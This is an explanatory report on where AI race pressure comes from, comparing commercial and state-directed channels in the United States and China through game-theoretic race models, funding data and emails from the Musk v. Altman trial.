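# Commercial and state-directed sources of AI race pressure in democracies and in China

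## What is race pressure, and how does it reach an AI developer?

Race pressure is a push to develop or release AI faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose if it had no rival. The rival may be another company or another country. The concern is mostly about safety, because a developer in a hurry may test a system less, release it earlier, or accept more doubt about how it will behave. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from late 2025. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses) if nobody took new measures. Their estimate was 10% or lower with pragmatic measures, so they seem to have thought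 the risk both serious and fairly responsive to effort.

However, that survey item covered developers and "state-like actors" together, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the experts had in mind companies racing each other or the United States racing China. The remedies for the two differ, because liability law and safety regulation act on companies, while a treaty has to bind governments first.

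*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, uses "technological race" to mean a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. That reward makes speed more valuable, so developers give up more when they take time for safety work. A developer is therefore under race pressure if it would move more slowly, or more carefully, without its rival. Plenty of competition involves no such pressure. The paper gives the price war as an example of a contest that companies would rather avoid and that mostly benefits the public. Competition can even reward care, since buyers will pay less for a product they can see is dangerous.

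Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this kind of pressure at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expected AI to match people at everything within perhaps one or two years and wished the world had five to ten. When the interviewer pointed out that Anthropic could slow down, Amodei replied that it could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he would be left competing with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the two of them could work that out.

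By Amodei's own account, Anthropic is under race pressure. But a developer can move fast without such pressure, because some founders would hurry even if they had no competitors. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, speaking in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), observed that the founding documents of some American labs give artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people) as the reason the company exists. Removing a competitor might also make a developer less careful. Askell and colleagues note that a company able to shut out all future competitors would probably have weaker market reasons to invest in safety.

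Race pressure does not always produce unsafe products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects must be shown case by case.

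### Two channels, and where geopolitics fits

Race pressure can reach a developer through a commercial channel made up of investors, customers, the market for staff and rival firms. Hassabis gave a small example at Davos. A year earlier, many people had thought that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was lagging behind OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hassabis described bringing back a "startup mentality" and getting used to putting new models into Google's products more and more quickly. He did not mention any government. He also did not mention cutting any safety work, so his example illustrates only the "faster" half of the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the "less careful" half as a general pattern in which one company announces a breakthrough and its competitors rush out their own releases, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned.

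The state-directed channel consists of government plans, subsidies, state investment, procurement and orders. China's military-civil fusion policy is an example. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes it as a comprehensive plan, built up over the past decade, to speed the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. A company under such a plan has a reason to deliver sooner even if no competitor is close.

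Geopolitical rivalry, the competition between states for power and security, is a source of pressure rather than a third channel. It can reach a company through a state order or a state-run programme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. It can also come through a contract, when a defence ministry that fears falling behind buys AI systems and sets the delivery dates. Investors are another route. If a fund manager believes that a Chinese company will soon take the market, she may back whichever American lab promises to move fastest. The pressure then arrives through the commercial channel without any official acting, though it originates partly in a rivalry between states.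 This can happen even if the belief is wrong. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but an investor who thinks otherwise will still fund labs that promise to move fast.

The opposite mistake is to treat every foreign competitor as a geopolitical rival. Edelman reports that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese open models, which users can download and run themselves. The companies are uncomfortable about this, but the models cost about 5% as much as American ones. An American lab that loses these customers is under commercial pressure, which would be the same if a Canadian firm offered the cheaper model.

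Both democracies and China have commercial and state-directed channels of race pressure. Segal points out that public funding and research drove American progress in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In July 2026, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI was exploring a plan to give the US government a 5% share of the company. China is a party-state, in which one ruling party controls the government, the courts and, when it chooses, the firms. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands the country's technology companies and directs their energy toward its goals. Those companies still compete for customers and private capital, and in some cases private capital supplies most of the money.

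### The developers in late 2026

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft is the other large holder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about a week before news of OpenAI's confidential filing, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres, also headed for the stock market that month. Google and Meta are already listed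 and can pay for AI out of advertising revenue. The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, whose first outside funding round raised more than $7 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of the round, and the top backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, as Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Alibaba and ByteDance are large private-sector internet groups with other businesses to draw on, while Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are younger companies that rely more on outside investors.

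Most of the evidence about democracies comes from the American companies on this list. This is because the United States had 40 notable AI models in 2024, compared with 15 for China and three for Europe, according to Segal. Findings about American labs may therefore reflect the unusual size of American capital markets as much as democracy, and they may not apply to France or Japan.

### Four tests for telling the sources apart

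Researchers can't remove a rival to see how a developer would behave without it, so evidence about the sources of race pressure has to be indirect. Four things can help identify them, though each can mislead: whose moves the developer reacts to, who pays it, how its private statements compare with its public ones, and whether its behaviour changes when a state acts.

A lab that brings forward a release after a domestic competitor's launch, but does nothing after a comparable foreign one, is probably under domestic commercial pressure. In the same podcast as Edelman, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed the "massive compute spend" of American technology companies to a race among the American labs to reach AGI first, and cited estimates of a trillion dollars or more for the following year. Looking at reactions can miss some of this pressure because, as Askell and colleagues note,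 a company can set its investment by what it expects others to do. A lab that spent months preparing for a rival's launch may not visibly react on the day. If the company that moved is Chinese, the timing alone also won't distinguish a fear of losing customers from a fear of Beijing.

Spending is better documented. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The years don't match and the comparison leaves out military spending, but the gap is so wide that neither problem seems likely to reverse it. This is decent evidence that private money funds most of the American side of the race, but weaker evidence about who sets the pace, because funders don't always have control. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts Microsoft's share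 of OpenAI at 27% and the OpenAI Foundation's at 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board.

DeepSeek's funding presents the same difficulty, with a state among the investors. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in its second round, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), in which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 relayed details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. Across both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% and state investors about 19%. The increase in state money may mean that Beijing was buying influence, or DeepSeek may simply have taken money from whoever had it. It doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, reportedly because the price of Nvidia's best chips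 kept rising and because it wanted a cushion in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. The percentages also measure money raised, not control, which Liang kept after the first round, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). But a party-state might be able to direct a company even if it owns none of it.

Public statements about rivals are weak evidence of race pressure. When Amodei said that Chinese competition prevents a slowdown, he was arguing for the ban on chip sales, and a sincere fear would sound the same as a lobbying point. Edelman suspects that in the United States talk of a race with China is largely "a rationalization of policy", while in China the idea of a race is more entrenched. Emails, board papers and other documents not meant for publication are better evidence. They can also show that a company planned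 around a rival's expected launch, which can't be seen from release dates. But outsiders usually see such documents because a litigant or a leaker selected them, and far fewer emerge from Chinese companies than from American ones. Private statements can also be made for effect. Jiang reports that Liang repeatedly told investors of a commitment to pursuing AGI, but a founder raising billions has reasons to sound ambitious.

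State action comes closest to an experiment. If a developer's pace changes when a government restricts, pays or threatens it, the government has some influence over that pace. Chan says that American controls on chip exports are slowing Chinese labs in the near term by limiting their computing power. That shows a state can hold a developer back, but it gives little evidence of why the developer was hurrying, since a lab with too few chips slows down whatever its motive. A lack of response is ambiguous, because the company may not care what the government wants or may have adjusted months earlier when it saw the rule coming. The intervention can also alter the pressure under study. Chan says the export controls have led Chinese policymakers and chipmakers to commit more strongly to a domestic chip industry, so a comparison of Chinese AI before and after the controls mixes the effects of reduced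 computing power with those of a stronger state push.

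## Why would competition make a developer accept more risk, and does it matter who the rival is?

A developer that spends time on safety gives its rivals a chance to finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem, and several later models of AI races start from it. The competitors in it are "teams", which could be companies or countries, so the model can help show whether it matters which kind of rival a developer faces.

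### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how quickly it could build the AI with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, since its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

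A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up the capability gap. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − gap, so winning is worth slightly less than s − gap to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

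s − gap ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ gap/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and gap/e.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If both teams took full precautions, the leader would win and get 1, while the runner-up would get 0.5. But the runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would get it almost 0.8. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.4. At that point the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.2 it gets by losing, so it stops. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster, and the payoffs have fallen from 1 to 0.4 for the leader and from 0.5 to 0.2 for the runner-up.

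### Two hostile states against five half-hostile firms

More teams make the race more dangerous because they crowd the front. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible gaps gives

expected safety = (1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)) / (e(n + 1)).

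This is the chance that the race ends without a disaster when everyone's capability is known. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these values:

| Competitors | All capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | No capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
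| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.278 | 0.400 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.444 | 1.000 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |

With all capabilities known, a race between two fully hostile states is almost as dangerous as one between five half-hostile firms, with expected safety of 0.333 and 0.328. The example shows that a race between companies can be as dangerous as one between enemies if there are enough companies to offset their milder enmity. The comparison is only an illustration, since nobody has measured enmity on this scale and the near-tie depends on the values chosen. If the firms' enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.5, their expected safety would be 0.397, and at 0.6 it would be 0.277. Doubling the assumed spread of capability has the same effect as halving enmity, because wider gaps leave less to gain by skimping on safety.

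The table also shows the paper's most surprising result, that teams take the most precautions when nobody knows who is ahead. A later model of races for military technology, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualifies this, because states that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart in the race and compete less.

The risk a developer accepts can also depend on how quickly it sees what its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, the race ends by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms can keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain. Secrecy about conduct can therefore make a race more dangerous even though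 secrecy about capabilities may make it safer, and in practice developers would find it hard to keep one secret without the other.

### What changes with the identity of the rival

In the condition s ≤ gap/e, e is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity but noted that a refined version of the model could vary it. In that version the leader has to hold off each rival separately, so the rival with the lowest ratio of gap to enmity sets the limit. For example, an American lab might have a domestic rival 0.1 behind it with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival 0.3 behind it with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival would limit the leader's safety to 0.4 and the Chinese one to 0.3, so the more distant rival lowers safety more. If the Chinese rival were 0.5 behind, the domestic one would set the limit. A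 rival's nationality therefore matters only through its hostility and its distance, and the dispute over whom American labs are racing is partly about the actual gaps between labs.

One reason to expect more enmity between states is the belief that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, but a government that holds this belief will see a rival's victory as close to a disaster. Rendall and colleagues think officials might then tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Milder hostility allows more caution. In a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that trails a moderately adversarial competitor doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

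Companies can lower their enmity by changing what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model by having every firm pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. If all the firms valued the donations as much as their own winnings, pledging half of those profits would halve the effective enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and initially full enmity, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. It is hard to see what a government could pledge that would similarly lower enmity with a rival afraid of military domination.

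However, companies don't need to hate each other to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

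Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for a lab to accept risk. The first is that speed improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. The second is that a catastrophe would hit every lab, so each one ignores most of the danger its own speed creates. In Gan's example, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 12% if arriving early no longer helps a lab win the prize, to 33% if each lab instead counts all the danger from its own research, and to 6% if all the labs adopt the pace that is best for them jointly. These figures are not forecasts, since the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half of their computing power into research. But the example shows how the two reasons reinforce each other, since either one alone produces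 a much slower race.

### How markets can reward care

In the race model, the only benefit a team gets from precautions is a lower chance of disaster. Companies can also lose customers if a product is visibly dangerous. Askell and colleagues add that a failure damages a company's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a selfish reason to be careful.

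Competition can strengthen that reason. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled competing firms that all build on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that reduces such errors lowers its own costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. The model provider, however, may spend too little because it can't charge for the whole benefit. Tsoy's analysis covers only these lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

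Market incentives are weakest for preventing catastrophes. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system, any more than they can judge aviation software, and that the developer may be overconfident too. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor strategy if one failure might be irreversible. Liability is also limited, since a company can't pay out more than it has. And many of the victims may never have been customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people depicted in AI-generated intimate images without their consent, who suffer harms that the developer doesn't. So a lab could respond well to its customers' complaints and still expose everyone else to too much risk.

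The prize for being first may also be smaller than the race model assumes. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation, and that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to release prematurely to gain a first-mover advantage, or to hold back so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

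Theory alone doesn't settle whether a government or a company would be more careful in an AI race. A government running its own AI programme has no customers to lose and can usually limit its own liability, which suggests it would face fewer constraints on taking risks than a company. But it also has reason to consider harm to its whole population, whereas a company mostly considers harm to itself.

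### What the race model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams earn nothing until the race ends, whereas real labs sell each model as they develop it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that earn profits throughout and can change speed at any time. A disaster would end those profits, and one becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint can both be stable, and if it is high, only restraint is. Revenue gives a firm something to lose, but it also rewards speed, because each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

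The race model also has a single decision about safety, whereas labs make a new one with every release. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful teams spend more and move more slowly each round. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play such a race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. In data from 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe play. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but it came from an exploratory analysis after the experiment's preregistered hypotheses had failed. The risk also fell only on the player who took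 it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

The model also leaves out regulation, which can change the result a lot. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose a rule bars both teams from setting safety below 0.6. The runner-up can then no longer undercut a leader whose safety is just under 0.8, so the leader's safety nearly doubles from 0.4. If the rule binds only the leader, the runner-up can win with safety just under 0.4, and the rule has changed the winner without making anyone safer. Who the rival is therefore matters a great deal, because a national regulator can bind two domestic companies but not a foreign one.

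Finally, real companies and governments race at the same time. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) acknowledge several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but their model has only two countries and assumes that governments guide what their firms do. Gan models firms but leaves out foreign rivals. Neither model can represent a government that speeds up the race between its own companies by rewarding the fastest, or a company that uses a foreign threat to win public money.

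## Did the race at the frontier begin between companies or between states?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk planned OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google. The evidence for this is unusually good because a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, made many private emails, messages and diary entries public. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Most of the documents date from years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of motive than the later testimony.

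### Google and DeepMind, 2014 to 2016

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 for a reported $400–650 million (Digitpatrox, *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*). Its co-founder Demis Hassabis continued to run it. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). He also testified that an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page helped motivate him to start OpenAI. Page reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds (R&D World, *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, 2026).

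On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost definitely nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original was a wartime government programme, but Altman proposed a private nonprofit with start-up-style pay and didn't mention any foreign country. His argument depends heavily on the claim that AI is coming regardless. A founder who believes that will see little harm in joining the race, even if he would have preferred that there be no race.

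OpenAI faced competition from DeepMind for staff on the day it launched, 11 December 2015. Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to pay even more, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Although OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, competition for staff already put it under commercial pressure.

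Musk wanted speed as well as talent. That same month he asked OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, in an email that OpenAI (2024) has published. He later told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, since "Sense of urgency is not as high". This is direct evidence of race pressure, because Musk was reconsidering the organisation's form to speed it up and gave a rival's progress as the reason.

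The founders' hostility toward DeepMind also complicates the idea that companies care less about losing than states do. Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with that belief has an enmity close to 1, the level one might expect between enemy states. The emails are much stronger evidence that the founders feared Hassabis than that he deserved it. In January 2016 he had raised a safety concern of his own, writing to Musk that publishing AI openly could be "very dangerous".

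### Computing costs and Musk's departure

In 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2. Brockman testified that the first version ran on 16 processor cores, and that each week the team doubled the cores and the system became twice as good, according to a copy of The Verge's trial coverage on AIChief. He also said that DeepMind, which was working on a different game, "had nothing" yet, which contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release its technology openly. So competition with DeepMind influenced how much OpenAI shared as well as how fast it worked.

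In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million in hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought spending would then have to grow exponentially, but that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, already had around 100,000 chips. OpenAI (2024) says its founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected a nonprofit to raise.

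It is hard to tell how much of this need came from the rivalry. Larger experiments were producing better systems, so a lab with no competitors would also have wanted more chips. But Sutskever was also comparing OpenAI with Google. In June he had written that the smallest cluster "for being competitive" was now 10 to 100 times larger than before, and in July he hoped that a new kind of chip would put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google. This rivalry made it harder to wait for prices to fall.

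Musk and the other founders agreed in principle to create a for-profit company, but he wanted majority ownership, initial control and the chief executive's job. The talks failed in September 2017. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed merging it into Tesla, his car company, whose revenue could pay for the research. The others refused, and he left in February, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. That month Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could. By December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically, and told its leaders to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it".

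These emails contain much more about going faster than about taking less care. On the day Musk warned of certain failure, Brockman replied that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety and was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it also said it would merge with another organisation that shared its values if doing so would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. Its leaders clearly understood the danger, but these statements don't establish whether such promises survive commercial pressure.

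### Microsoft, Anthropic and ChatGPT

OpenAI's new for-profit arm capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The main backer was Microsoft, whose rivals were also companies. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that emails between Microsoft executives show the company was driven partly by fear of losing out to Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, and that Microsoft had followed DeepMind's breakthroughs to see how it could take part.

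Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Even if he was right, Microsoft had a reason to back OpenAI, because a cloud company gains from hosting a promising customer and loses if a competitor hosts it instead. Ordinary competition for cloud business could therefore fund a race to AGI even if the investor did not believe that AGI was near.

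Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Amodei presents it as a safer version of what came before, so the comparison was again with companies, above all OpenAI. The evidence here is weaker, because it is largely Anthropic's public account of itself and the lawsuit was about OpenAI. But as with OpenAI's founding in 2015, people who distrusted the leading lab started another one, and Musk did so again in 2023 with xAI. In the race model, each new team tends to make the race more dangerous. A more careful newcomer could still reduce the danger overall if it changed how the other labs behaved, which the model doesn't capture.

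Competition between companies is enough to explain several moves in the frontier race. OpenAI, which was founded to counter Google, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success put pressure on Google, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February and combined Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* reports that Google's recovery under Hassabis later led OpenAI to declare a "code red". The labs also competed for staff. In 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella that it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon".

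### Power, ambition and China

The founders said they feared one person controlling AGI, and they applied this to Musk as well as to Hassabis. Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). They turned down his terms, and Musk, their largest donor, stopped funding them. That makes the fear harder to dismiss as a cover story, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the founders raced mainly for profit.

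OpenAI's rival was a company, Google, but the original fear was that Google would use AGI to take power. The pressure became more commercial as computing costs rose and OpenAI had to satisfy investors. The original fear matters for restraint, because making Google pay for accidents would have done little to reassure someone who expected it to rule the world. A credible limit on what Google could do with AGI might have helped more.

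Ambition is another explanation, and the documents show plenty of it. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017 Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial, he acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI might now be worth more than $20 billion. An undated note among the exhibits combines both motives. PC Gamer attributes it to Altman, though this is uncertain. The writer complains of "race dynamics" with Hassabis, says "gotta get there first", and adds that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad".

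If ambition was the main cause, little would have changed without Google. I think ambition is the better explanation of the fight over who would own and run OpenAI, but not of the pay rises or Musk's complaints about urgency, which were responses to DeepMind in particular.

The best evidence that the race began between states is an exchange between Musk and Brockman on 21 July 2017. Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's new plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied "100% agreed" and proposed moving from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018, and eventually to a "Government project (when: ??)". Altman reportedly also raised China in a pitch to US officials in 2017.

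China was therefore on the founders' minds well before ChatGPT, but the exchange is weak evidence that concern about China started their race. OpenAI was already 19 months old, and Musk and Brockman had discussed abandoning the pure nonprofit structure eight days earlier. Musk called China "another reason", which implies he already had others. He was also worried about China taking OpenAI's work, which is different from China getting there first. Brockman was answering his largest donor, so he had an incentive to agree.

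The Chinese plan shows that a government was pursuing leadership in AI years before the boom, and OpenAI's emails can't explain why. In the United States, the race began between companies, and a second race between states may have begun separately.

### What the court decided, and what the exhibits can prove

On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because Musk had missed a three-year time limit, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reports. Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed promises and charitable money, not why the labs were in a hurry.

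The trial offers some corroboration, since both sides named Google as the rival even though they disagreed about Musk's motives. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, while Musk testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google.

Both litigants also chose which documents to show. Musk's court filing quoted him as insisting in a 2017 call that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer notes from that call, in which he asks how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation. The copy OpenAI published of the July 2017 exchange about China has a long passage blacked out just after Brockman's list.

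An email can show that someone saw a particular rival as a reason to act at the time, unless the writer was only trying to persuade the reader, but it can't show how often the subject came up. The lawsuit was about money, control and the nonprofit, so neither side had much need for emails about China. The emails are therefore good evidence that Google mattered to the founders, but the small number of references to China is much weaker evidence that they rarely thought about it. Some of the most sensitive discussions also left no transcript. Musk replied that it was best to talk by phone when Zilis pressed him about slowing Hassabis down.

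## How do investors and rival firms push American labs to move faster?

Competition among American labs now involves far more money than when Musk and Altman founded OpenAI. A new model usually costs more to train than the last one, so a lab often has to raise money before its earlier models have paid for themselves. Investors pay more for a stake in a lab that appears to be ahead. When a rival releases a better model, customers and researchers may move to it, which reduces the lab's revenue and makes its next round of fundraising harder. The lab therefore has a reason to release its own model sooner. This pressure especially affects safety testing, because much of it happens after training, when managers already have a launch date in mind.

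The financial steps are well documented. The evidence that a rival's launch leads to weaker testing is thinner and comes mostly from anonymous sources.

### Why the labs keep needing money

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors had to cover most of the difference, and they were still willing to do so in 2026. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

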